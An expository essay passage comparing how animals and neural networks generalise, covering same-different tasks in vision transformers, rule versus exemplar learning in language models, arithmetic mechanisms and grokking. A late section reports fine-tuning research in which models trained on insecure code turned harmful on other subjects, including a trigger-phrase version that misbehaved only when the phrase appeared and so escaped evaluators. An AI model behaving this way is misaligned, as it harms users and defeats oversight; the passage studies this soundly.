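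Ricci and colleagues call this rote memorisation, but if they are right about the templates, the networks memorised arrangements rather than items. Each template would be a narrow rule about where the patterns lie, but it would apply to patterns the network had never seen. A learner can therefore generalise at one level across items and at another across positions.

In a follow-up by the same three researchers, leading networks failed to apply the relation to new objects after hundreds of thousands of examples. *SpatialSim* reports that the problem was less severe when a network received each shape separately. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* says other researchers have cited the three researchers' work for the broader claim that networks without feedback connections can't learn the relation at all.

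That claim was too strong. Nautilus reports that in 2020 Christina Funke and Judy Borowski raised accuracy on the standard task above 90% by using a network with 50 layers instead of six. But their test pictures came from the same set of puzzles as their training pictures. In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers changed how the test pictures looked but kept the same-different relation. Networks trained on irregular curves could still judge other closed outlines, but they often failed with straight lines or arrows.

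Network designs meant to handle objects or relations better helped only partly. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, compared five such designs with an ordinary convolutional network. They trained each design ten times and tested it on 14 kinds of picture. Three of the five tended to do better on the kinds on which the ordinary network did worst, but none did well on all of them. Another could learn the task only if each object appeared alone in the centre of its own image.

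### Transfer from squiggles to photographs, but not back

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got much better results by starting from pretrained networks. They used four kinds of object: black squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. Each kind had 1,600 objects, with 1,200 for training, 300 for choosing the training settings and 100 for the final test. They trained each network on 6,400 images of one kind, half showing two identical objects and half two different ones, and then tested it on all four kinds. They repeated each training run five times and reported the median score.

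Their best network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches. In every layer, each patch can take in information from any other patch through a mechanism called attention, whereas a convolutional network can compare distant parts of an image only in its later layers. The transformer had already been pretrained with CLIP, a method in which a network learns to match 400 million images to their captions.

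| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs | Average of the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% | 68.5% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% | 72.6% |

The network trained on squiggles did almost as well on the other three kinds as on new squiggles. The one trained on photographs was almost perfect on coloured shapes but at chance on squiggles. Each network scored over 99% on new objects of the kind it was trained on, so an in-distribution test would not have distinguished them.

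Colour and texture probably explain most of this. Two different photographs nearly always differ in colour or texture, so a network can judge them without comparing their shapes. But squiggles are all black lines, so a network that compares only colour and texture will answer "same" to every pair and be right exactly half the time. A network trained on squiggles has to compare shapes, and this also works for photographs, because different things usually have different outlines.

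To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues tested networks trained on coloured shapes with pairs that matched in only some respects. A transformer without pretraining classified as "same" 86% of pairs that shared only their colour and 15% of pairs that shared only their shape. The CLIP transformer depended less on colour alone, but it classified as "same" 89% of pairs that had the same colour and texture but different shapes. This fell to 2% when the training shapes were plain grey.

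Like the agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line, the 89% is not clearly a mistake, because coloured shapes that differed in training always differed in colour, texture and outline together.

Some failures also come from where a network's cutoff between "same" and "different" lies. Tartaglini and colleagues calculated how often a network gives an identical pair a higher score for "same" than a non-identical pair, a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff. Guessing would give 50%. On this measure, the network trained on photographs scored 93% with characters, although its accuracy with them was only 68%. It scored 63% on the same measure with squiggles. Moving the cutoff would therefore correct many of the errors on characters but few of those on squiggles.

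The medians in the table also hide failures in individual runs. Most of the networks trained on squiggles transferred almost perfectly, but one of the five did substantially worse on all three other kinds. The same happened to two of the five convolutional networks trained on characters. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples, so that order can determine whether a network learns the rule that transfers. Five runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

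### "Same" as "similar enough"

The best network does not seem to need matching pixels to judge two objects the same. Tartaglini and colleagues tested their networks on realistic computer-generated scenes of two objects on a table, each turned at random, so that even two copies of the same mug had different pixels. Without further training, the CLIP transformers got a median of 80% to 90% right, whereas a network that relied on matching pixels would have failed.

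This tolerance also causes errors. When the two objects in each "different" pair were mirror images, the squiggle-trained network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on squiggles and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters. It classified almost every pair of characters as "same". Pretraining may be responsible, because developers often flip images from left to right to get more training examples, which trains a network to ignore left-right orientation. The network also classified nearly all pairs of rectangles as "same", including pairs with slightly different proportions, but its score for "same" was higher on average when the rectangles were identical.

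Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the network makes a "fuzzy" comparison and classifies two objects as "same" when they are similar enough. It learned its cutoff from squiggles, which differ from one another more than rectangles do. Zentall and colleagues similarly suggest that animals and people differ only in how much variation they accept as "same".

Training on objects without meaningful features does not solve the problem. Tartaglini and colleagues also trained the CLIP transformer on squares of random dots, hoping to force it to compare whole objects. It reached about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs but stayed at chance on squiggles, probably because it compared only a small patch of each object, such as one corner. This would work for random dots, since two different squares almost never have the same corner, but it would often fail for squiggles, because the corners of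 both are often blank. Comparing corners would be another general rule that is also a shortcut, like choosing the brighter picture.

### Comparing objects inside the network

Test scores don't show how the network makes its comparison. With animals, researchers have to infer this from behaviour, but with a network they can record and change the activity of every unit. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers trained to judge whether two objects were the same. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, which made 256 combinations, and two objects counted as the same only if both shape and colour matched. The researchers varied the exact shade of each pixel at random, so the networks could not succeed by comparing single pixels.

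They first measured which patches take in information from which others. In the early layers of the 12-layer CLIP transformer, attention runs mostly between patches of the same object. From around layer 6, the patches of one object attend mainly to those of the other. This suggests that the network first identifies each object and then compares the two. A transformer without pretraining did not show this sequence and scored 80.5% on withheld images, compared with 99.3% for the CLIP transformer.

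But attention shows only where information could flow, not whether the network uses it. For that, the researchers used interchange interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define these as setting part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input. For example, to find out whether a network stores an object's colour separately from its shape and uses it in the comparison:

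1. Take a picture of an orange cross and a brown cross. The network answers "different", because the colours differ.
2. Run the network on a second picture, with a brown star and a green star, and record its activity for the brown star in an early layer.
3. Run the network on the first picture again. In the same layer, replace the part of the orange cross's activity that carries colour with the corresponding part from the brown star, and leave everything else alone.
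4. Let the remaining layers finish. If that part carries colour and the later layers use it, the network should now answer "same", as it would for two brown crosses.

The correct answer for each picture on its own is "different", so the network can't copy the answer "same" from the second picture. The change has to come from combining the brown with the cross.

The part that carries colour is hard to find because no single unit carries it. Lepori and colleagues searched for combinations of units where such swaps worked, then checked them on pictures not used in the search. They found separate parts for colour and shape in the early layers, and could change one without affecting the other.

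A sufficiently flexible search might find a "colour" part in almost any network. Geiger and colleagues argue that whether it does depends on which ways of regrouping the units we allow. Lepori and colleagues allowed only rotations, which mix units in fixed proportions. When they took the colour from the wrong object in the second picture, the swaps succeeded no more often than chance. Swaps from layer 5 onwards also failed, which would be odd if the search could make any swap work.

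The researchers then tested whether the comparison depends on familiar colours and shapes. They took two objects that differed only in colour and replaced the colour part of both representations with the same artificial values. If the comparison works for any content, the network's output should now be "same". It usually was when the researchers made the new values by adding those of two real objects, and somewhat less often when they averaged them. It rarely was when they drew each number separately from the range found in real objects, and the comparison failed with completely random numbers.

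So the network doesn't rely on a list of known objects, but its comparison doesn't work for arbitrary content either. The importance of the second result is debatable. A general rule needs to cover only what the learner can perceive, and random numbers may not correspond to any colour. We would not expect a person who can match any two colours to match two patterns of brain activity that no light could produce. The failure limits what we can say about the mechanism, but it is weak evidence against a general rule for pictures.

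### Matching relations

Lepori and colleagues also gave the networks a form of relational matching. Each image contained two pairs of objects, one of them always in the top left corner. The correct answer was "same" if the objects matched within both pairs or within neither, and "different" otherwise. The networks judged four objects in one image, whereas chimpanzees and baboons had to choose between two pairs, but both tasks require comparing one relation with another.

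The table compares transformers with different pretraining on the two tasks. DINO and DINOv2 learn from images without labels or captions, and MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Pretraining | Images in pretraining | Same/different, withheld images | Same/different, realistic scenes | Relational matching, withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
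| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

In the CLIP transformer, attention ran first within each object, then between the two objects of a pair, and then between the pairs, which is the order one would expect for solving the task. At layer 5, the researchers found one pattern of activity that stood for "same" and another that stood for "different", whatever the objects looked like. When they added the "different" pattern to an identical pair, the network usually treated the pair as different and changed its final answer. Adding the pattern a pair already had made very little difference.

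Geiger and colleagues say that to represent something, an internal state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting it. The "same" pattern seems to meet all three conditions, since adding it to a pair whose members differ makes the network treat them as identical. DINOv2 gave similar results. The other three pretrained transformers did not, although they scored between 88% and 93% on relational matching, so a high score on that task doesn't guarantee that a network has a single representation of sameness.

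The networks might have matched the pairs by how much their objects varied, as Penn and his co-authors suspect animals do. A pair that differs only in colour counts as "different" here, as does one that differs in colour and shape, so a network that compared amounts of variation would sometimes fail to match the two. But if the researchers drew "different" pairs evenly from all possible ones, about 88% of them differed in both respects. Only about 5% of images would then combine a pair that differs in one respect with a pair that differs in both, so a network matching by variation could still score 95%. The CLIP transformer did better than that, but a test made up only of such images would be more convincing.

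### Pretraining and the size of the training set

Pigeons needed about 256 pictures before their same/different rule transferred fully. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a convolutional network from scratch on 1,200 squiggles. Its training error fell to zero, but it performed at chance on new squiggles, so it had evidently memorised the training images. But a pigeon has spent its life looking at things before an experiment starts, so a pretrained network is the fairer comparison.

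Pretraining gives networks variety, as a large training set does for pigeons, and the networks with the most pretraining did best. But the number of images can't be the whole explanation. MAE beat ImageNet pretraining at relational matching with less than a tenth of the images, and DINOv2 was at chance on realistic scenes despite its 142 million. CLIP differs from the others in its captions as well as its size. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "two of" may help a network to separate same from different, much as labels helped children and chimpanzees, but nobody has isolated this effect.

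Pretraining alone doesn't supply the rule either. Tartaglini and colleagues left the CLIP transformer's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The classifier got 82% of new squiggles right but no more than 56% of any other kind of object. A rule that transferred appeared only when training on squiggles changed the whole network. All four networks in the first table had the same pretraining and number of training objects, yet they transferred very differently. For these networks, the cues the training set left available mattered more than its size.

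The size of the training set also matters. Tartaglini and colleagues report that a transformer pretrained on ImageNet needed at least 1,024 different squiggles, in at least 25,600 images, to do well outside its training set. Their experiment is the closest counterpart to those that enlarged pigeons' training sets, because it varies the number of items in the task itself, whereas pretraining is more like the experience an animal brings to the task.

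Lepori and colleagues trained transformers without pretraining but added two training objectives. One encouraged the network to store colour and shape separately, and the other encouraged it to attend within objects first and between them later. Either objective raised accuracy on the same/different task from 76.5% to about 94%, but relational matching rose from chance to 94% only when the researchers used both. Pretraining may therefore help mainly by giving a network separate descriptions of objects and a suitable order for comparing them, though the network can also acquire these in other ways.

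*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks fail to generalise the relation after ordinary training but succeed after meta-learning. In meta-learning, a network is trained on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, much as Harlow's monkeys practised on hundreds of pairs of objects. Puebla had told Nautilus that convolutional networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, while Funke had warned against claiming that they could not learn the concept. The newer result supports Funke, since the earlier failures were at least partly due to the training.

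### A general rule or a wide but bounded one

The networks trained on photographs learned a rule that works for any number of new photographs and coloured shapes but fails when colour and texture no longer distinguish the objects. We would expect this limit if the networks compare surfaces rather than shapes.

The CLIP transformer trained on squiggles is a better candidate for a general rule. It transferred to realistic scenes and to objects with colours and textures that were absent from its same/different training. Most of its errors with mirror images and rectangles come from accepting too much as "same" rather than from failing to apply the relation to new items. A person might also call a mug and its mirror image the same. But accepting too much as "same" doesn't fully explain the model's errors with arrows, which perhaps occurred because the parts of each arrow were hard to separate.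 Also, one training run in five did not produce the rule at all.

An experiment could test whether the network makes one comparison for all objects or several that happen to give the same answers. Researchers could train it further on squiggles that differ only slightly, so that it has to become stricter about what counts as "same", and then test it on photographs and characters. If the network makes one comparison with one cutoff, it should become stricter about photographs and characters too. If it becomes stricter only about squiggles, it has separate rules for different kinds of object.

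Even a single strict comparison would not amount to a concept of sameness in the sense used here. Lepori and colleagues trained separate networks for same/different judgements and relational matching, so neither network had to apply what it learned in one task to the other.

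## Stored examples, heuristics and rules in language models

A language model is a network, usually a transformer, trained to predict the next piece of a text. It can take in new information through further training, which changes its weights, or from the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. Learning from the prompt, known as in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged. Either way, a model that has seen a few examples might handle a new case by applying a rule or by comparing it with the examples.

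### The partial-exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a test from psychology to tell the two kinds of generalisation apart. The learner sees objects that each have a colour and a shape, and learns a made-up name for each. Two colours and two shapes make four objects, and the experimenter withholds one.

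| Object | Name in training | Applying the rule "green means dax" | Comparing with stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | Dax | Dax | Dax |
| Purple diamond | Fep | Fep | Fep |
| Purple circle | Fep | Fep | Fep |
| Green circle | Withheld | Dax | Either name |

The green circle has the colour of a dax and the shape of a fep, so a learner that goes by resemblance has little reason to prefer either name, though it may still lean towards one. Suppose that each differing feature halves the similarity between two objects. The green circle then has a similarity of 0.5 to the one dax and a total of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 to the two feps, so a learner that chooses names in proportion to these totals would say "dax" 40% of the time. If the experimenter shows the green diamond twice as often to balance the names, this rises to 57%. Both figures are far from the 100% expected of a learner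 that follows the rule.

A learner might also say "fep" because it finds shapes easier than colours. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore added two other conditions. In one, the learner sees only the green diamond and the purple circle. Colour and shape then predict the name equally well, so the learner's choice for the green circle shows which feature it prefers. In the other condition, it sees only the two diamonds. Both kinds of learner should then call the green circle a dax, because it shares nothing with the fep. The drop in accuracy from this condition to partial exposure measures how far the learner relies on stored examples.

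They checked the measure on simple statistical models whose methods they knew. A linear model, which adds up a value for each feature, showed no drop, while a model built on similarity showed a large one. Small neural networks fell in between, and the larger ones were closer to the similarity model.

The linear model's result shows that a learner can count as "rule-based" here just by adding up cues. Let a dax be worth 1 and a fep 0, and suppose the learner adds a value for colour to a value for shape. Whatever the separate values are, the total for a green circle must equal the total for a green diamond, minus that for a purple diamond, plus that for a purple circle. This gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the learner says "dax". A pigeon that follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule would therefore also count as rule-based. The test can show that a learner isn't relying on memorised objects or simple resemblance,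 but we need something like the patterning test to distinguish a rule from a sum of cues.

### Learning in the weights and in the prompt

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch and gave them the partial-exposure test in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. To test learning in the weights, they kept each object's name the same throughout training and made the prompt uninformative. On the withheld combination, the transformer followed the rule completely.

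To test learning from the prompt, they first trained a transformer on prompts that each contained 12 named examples. The names changed at random from one prompt to the next, so the transformer could get the answer only from the prompt. They then put the partial-exposure examples in the prompt, and the transformer chose the two names equally often, as a learner that compares examples would. The prompt also included a third name, which lets us distinguish this even split from guessing among all the names.

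The same kind of network can thus generalise differently from the two sources. But the amount of exposure also differed, since the first transformer received the same kinds of object repeatedly and the second received only a dozen examples.

A pretrained language model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule. The objects were now pairs of colour and shape words, with nonsense words as names. When neither feature was more informative, the model went by colour more often than shape. Compared with that baseline, it went by colour more often when colour predicted the name, and by shape more often when shape did. A model with 7 billion weights shifted less, and one with a billion hardly at all.

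Chan and colleagues suggest that large models learn to apply rules that depend on few features because language is full of such rules. To test this, they trained a small transformer on prompts that could only be solved with a one-feature rule, and it then applied such rules in new prompts. This shows that training data can produce the tendency, but not that language produced it in the large model. Making the small transformers bigger did not produce it.

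Later work suggests that pretrained models generalise better from sentences in the prompt than from fine-tuning on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used sentences about invented celebrities, such as one that names Daphne Barrington and then describes her as the director of a certain film. The test gave the description and four names to choose from, which makes it a verbal counterpart of the symmetry test that pigeons usually fail. A model fine-tuned on the sentences got almost none right, but with all the sentences in its prompt it got nearly all of them right.

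The near-zero score makes fine-tuning look worse than it is, because guessing would give 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, and those names belonged to other celebrities. This preference for names that tend to come second hid whatever else the model had learned.

The prompt's advantage was smaller with other data, including nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". When the facts belonged to a large structure of 110 categories, fine-tuned models reversed them more often than chance, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. When the training data contained only one fact about a category, even the prompt helped very little.

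A model with the sentences in its prompt can also refer back to them when it processes the question, whereas a fine-tuned model must already have stored the fact in a form it can use in either direction. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the text in its prompt, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the sentences in the prompt. So a model's weights can store the reversed fact, but ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably put it there.

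In-context learning, the ability to learn from the prompt, can also appear during training and later fade. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a simplified model in which a switch selects either a predictor that uses the weights or one that uses the prompt. The training data determine which predictor it selects.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a related change in transformers that learn to continue random sequences. The training sequences come from a fixed set of processes, each with its own probabilities for what follows what. A transformer can memorise these processes and identify which one produced a sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new processes. With an intermediate number of training processes, the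 transformer used the general method for a while, then overfitted to the training set as memorising replaced that method. This is the opposite of the order expected if learning moves from less general levels to more general ones.

### Resemblance and instructions in recent models

*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) examines how five small models find what a few words have in common. Given four words from a category, such as four sports, the models raised the probability of other words in that category more than that of words outside it. The paper proposes that the models do this in two steps. They first average their representations of the four words, which already helps because it keeps the features the words share and partly cancels out the others. They then strengthen the features that usually matter in such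 comparisons. For instance, being a bird usually matters more than having a vowel as the second letter.

To test this, the researchers tried to predict how the earlier words change the model's internal activity. A single fixed reweighting of the average reached over 80% of the best possible score for new lists in most layers. It did much better than a method that could not reweight features, and about as well as a more flexible method that could treat each list differently. But word order, which the average ignores, also had a large effect. And the categories were mostly familiar, so the models may only have needed to recognise them.

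On this account, a model generalises by similarity, but it has learned in pretraining which kinds of similarity tend to matter. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments with made-up verbs. Some models extended a verb such as "blorked" from active to passive sentences, but only in the experiment that made it easiest to link the verb to a real one such as "drink". The paper concludes that people can generalise from the form of sentences alone, while the models depend on similarity of meaning.

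Models can do more when they are given an explicit rule. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), one prompt contained rare pairs of letters but asked for an ordinary English story. Another described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only repeated what they had read, the two stories should have contained about the same number of rare pairs. Most of the five models used clearly more of them in the new-language story, though one did not do so reliably when the researchers analysed its unedited output. The pairs also had some effect on every model when they were irrelevant, so none followed the instructions perfectly.

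### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Addition has a well-known general rule, so it is a good test of what a model has learned. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. The numbers and answers lay between 0 and 1,000, a range in which Llama3-8B processes each number as a single symbol rather than digit by digit.

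The researchers swapped activity between problems to find the parts of the network that matter, much as was done with the vision transformers. These parts accounted for 96% of its performance. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough. For each of the four operations, the researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units to simple numerical patterns.

One unit, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other units become active under conditions such as an even first number. Narrow patterns like these might combine to give 158. Suppose some units raise the probability of even answers and others raise the probability of answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 in the range fit both patterns, and a unit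 that raises the probability of numbers from 140 to 160 would then make 158 the most likely answer.

The researchers switched units off to check that the model uses them. They first switched off all the units of one type, such as those for an even first number. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on others. Then, for each problem, they switched off the units that its numbers should activate. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other units. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 units per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers predicted from the numbers alone which units would matter for each problem.

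Nikankin and colleagues call the method a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising and a general procedure. Like one of a pigeon's if–then rules, each unit covers many problems but not all. There are 501,501 additions with numbers and answers from 0 to 1,000, so 3,200 units could not cover them all if each stored only one. The difference is that a pigeon needs only one rule to respond to a display, while many units contribute to each of the language model's answers and none is enough alone.

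This also means the model fails differently from a pigeon with three rules, which has no rule to apply when the sample is new. The model got problems wrong because its relevant units together gave the right answer too little support, even though those problems had slightly more relevant units on average.

The researchers came up with the list of patterns themselves and may have missed a simpler description of what the units do together. The explanation is also incomplete, because a unit can become active when the answer is between 150 and 180 only if an earlier part of the network has already computed the approximate answer.

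### From memorised sums to a general procedure

A much smaller network, trained on modular addition, shows what a general procedure for addition can look like. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 100 + 20 = 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Researchers train the network on some of these sums and test it on the rest.

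Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers do this. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It can get the combined angle by multiplying and adding sines and cosines, because cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. In effect, it then gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* the score

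Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

Here *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle, and the network adds up the scores for several values of *k*. For 100 + 20, the right answer scores 1 when *k* = 1, but its neighbour 8 scores 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose 8. Adding the scores for *k* = 40 gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbour 0.39. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight of these values of *k*, called frequencies, in their networks.

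At first the network memorises the training sums and fails on the others, which it gets right only much later. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) credits Power and colleagues with identifying this delayed generalisation, known as grokking. The improvement looks sudden in the test scores, but Nanda and colleagues found three gradual phases in the weights. The network memorises, then builds the general procedure alongside the memorised answers, and finally removes the memorising parts. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers interfere with the procedure, so most of the procedure is in place before the test score improves.

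Testing the network on withheld sums could not show on its own that it has one general procedure, because a network with 113 separate rules, such as "if the first number is 20, move the second forward by 20", would also pass. The withheld arrangements of duck, apple and grapes had the same limitation. The evidence for a single procedure comes from the network's weights and from experiments in which the researchers removed particular frequencies.

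*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* notes in its review of earlier work that other training settings can lead to a different mechanism for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of a network come to dominate because their random starting weights favour them.

In the one case researchers have followed, a large language model did not go through the same change. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training and found that it already used the heuristics at the earliest point where it was good at arithmetic. More of the heuristics found in the final model appeared as training continued, and the researchers saw no sign that these had replaced an earlier method.

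Yet larger models may also use circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent a number as a point on a helix, a rising spiral, and combine the helices for two numbers into one for their sum. In one model, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer and layers 19 to 27 mostly read from it. At some layers, a description with nine parameters fitted the activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

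Nikankin and colleagues regard such circular features as only part of the mechanism, but the helix and the heuristics could be different stages of one process. A point's height on the helix gives the rough size of the answer, and its position on the circle gives something like a remainder. Units that respond to particular parts of the helix would then respond to ranges and remainders, as the heuristics do. If so, changing the helix for the answer from 158 to 258 should switch off the unit for 150 to 180 and switch on units for ranges that include 258.

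### Transfer between hidden rules

Researchers can also test what a network has learned by checking whether it learns a related task faster. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, used this test on small transformers that learned by trial and error and had no training on language. In the game, nine pieces of various shapes and colours lie on a board of 36 squares, with a bucket at each corner. The agent has to clear the board by moving the pieces into the buckets. A hidden rule determines which piece may go into which bucket, and the agent finds out only whether each move is allowed.

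Some agents received the board as a grid, with separate inputs for the colour and shape on every square. Others received a list of pieces, each with its colour, shape and position. The researchers trained agents on one rule, then switched them to another. They compared how long these agents and new agents took to make ten correct moves in a row.

The agents with the list transferred mostly between related rules. After learning to remove pieces in reading order, and separately to put each piece in the nearest bucket, they learned the combination in about a fifth of the usual time. Agents with the grid gained little from the same preparation. Learning unrelated rules first slowed both kinds of agent, especially those with the list. Several unrelated sequences made agents with the list take more than three times as long as new agents to learn a rule that combined colours with an order of buckets,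 while agents with the grid usually took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long.

Mathew and colleagues doubt that the agents with the grid learned a stable abstraction, because transfer depended heavily on the training run. Some agents that had already learned to use the buckets in clockwise order took longer to relearn this rule than new agents took to learn it. The researchers are more confident about the agents with the list and credit them with reusable abstractions.

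The contrast is less clear than this suggests. After practising only the colour part, agents with the grid learned the rule about colours and buckets in about 13% of the usual time, while agents with the list still needed about half the usual time after practising both parts. Mathew and colleagues see interference as a sign that the agents had learned something abstract, but any strong habit that conflicts with the new rule would also slow learning.

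The grid agents generalised poorly to new arrangements. Their training used only half of the squares, in a checkerboard pattern. When pieces could appear anywhere, their error rate commonly rose from 25–35% to 55–75%. This is unsurprising, because the inputs for the unused squares had always been zero, so training could not adjust the weights attached to them. The agents with the list took a different test, with 16 pieces instead of nine. They usually did worse too, but the drop was much smaller on rules that only matched a colour or shape to a bucket.

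The two tests differ, so we can't use them to rank the encodings. Mathew and colleagues also made hundreds of comparisons from a few runs and describe all the work as exploratory.

### Broad behaviour that depends on a cue

Fine-tuning can also change much more than the trainers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when people asked about other things. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

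In the controls, training on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not have the effect either, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving people flawed code when they have no reason to want it.

Training a model on thousands of examples of insecure code can also change how it behaves on other tasks. Tenenbaum's size principle would favour the hypothesis "write insecure code" over a broader one such as "harm the user", but only if the examples were a random sample of the behaviour to be learned. Here the trainers asked only for code, so the examples would all be code under either hypothesis, and the model may settle on whichever one its pretraining has made easier to learn.

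*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This explanation would account for bad behaviour on many subjects even if the model had learned no new general tendency. But it must also explain why fine-tuning on the same kind of code does no such damage when the request is educational.

In another version of their experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The models then misbehaved on other subjects only when the phrase was present. This result is also hard to explain by erosion of safeguards alone, which should have caused misbehaviour without the phrase as well.

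The trigger version also shows that a behaviour can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. The behaviour extended to subjects absent from the fine-tuning examples, but it appeared only when the trigger phrase was present. An evaluator who tested the model on hundreds of new subjects without using the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

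## What a test result shows about the level reached

Most claims about what a learner has learned rest on the same argument:

1. The learner answered new items correctly.
2. A learner with only a lower-level solution would have failed on them.
3. So the learner has a higher-level solution.

We can usually check the first premise by counting right answers. The second is much harder to establish, because it covers every lower-level solution, including those nobody has thought of.

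### Simpler solutions that nobody had tested

*Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’* (Buckner, 2011) describes an example from research on transitive inference, which is working out that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. In the standard test, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Choosing A over E would prove little, because A always brought a reward and E never did. B and D were each the right choice in one pairing and the wrong choice in another, so an animal that goes only by each item's own rewards should have no preference between them.

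Monkeys, rats and pigeons have passed this test by choosing B. But in 1991 von Fersen and three co-workers proposed that an item gains value just by appearing next to a better one. B appeared with A and C, while D appeared with C and E. Suppose A is worth 1, E is worth 0 and the others are worth 0.5, and each item also gains a fifth of the average value of its partners. B then has a value of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 and D has 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the animal chooses B without working out any order.

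Passing a test can rule out one simpler solution without ruling out all of them. Buckner argues that this kind of test is useful only for deciding between particular explanations, and that researchers often keep using it as a general sign of intelligence after new explanations have appeared. It is safer to name the lower-level solution being tested and reject only that one in the conclusion. For example, a pigeon that matches new cartoons is not relying only on memorised displays or on one rule per sample, but it could still be using some other solution short of the general rule.

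The second premise also assumes that the test items are new in the relevant respect. Even a freshly written puzzle may not be. If a language model's training data contained thousands of puzzles of the same type, the model may have learned a rule that works only for that type. Outsiders can rarely check whether the data contained such puzzles, because developers seldom publish the training data of their leading models.

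### Morgan's canon and "mere association"

Morgan's canon is a long-standing rule in psychology. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should not attribute an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. People often defend the rule by arguing that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, but Buckner agrees with the philosopher Elliott Sober that this defence fails.

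Buckner's own defence is that scientists in every field try to rule out alternative explanations, and that learning by association is an obvious one to check because it is so widespread. Researchers have found basic conditioning in sea slugs, fruit flies and even rats' spinal cords disconnected from the brain. This is a good reason to test for association first, but not to conclude that an animal uses it when another explanation fits the results equally well.

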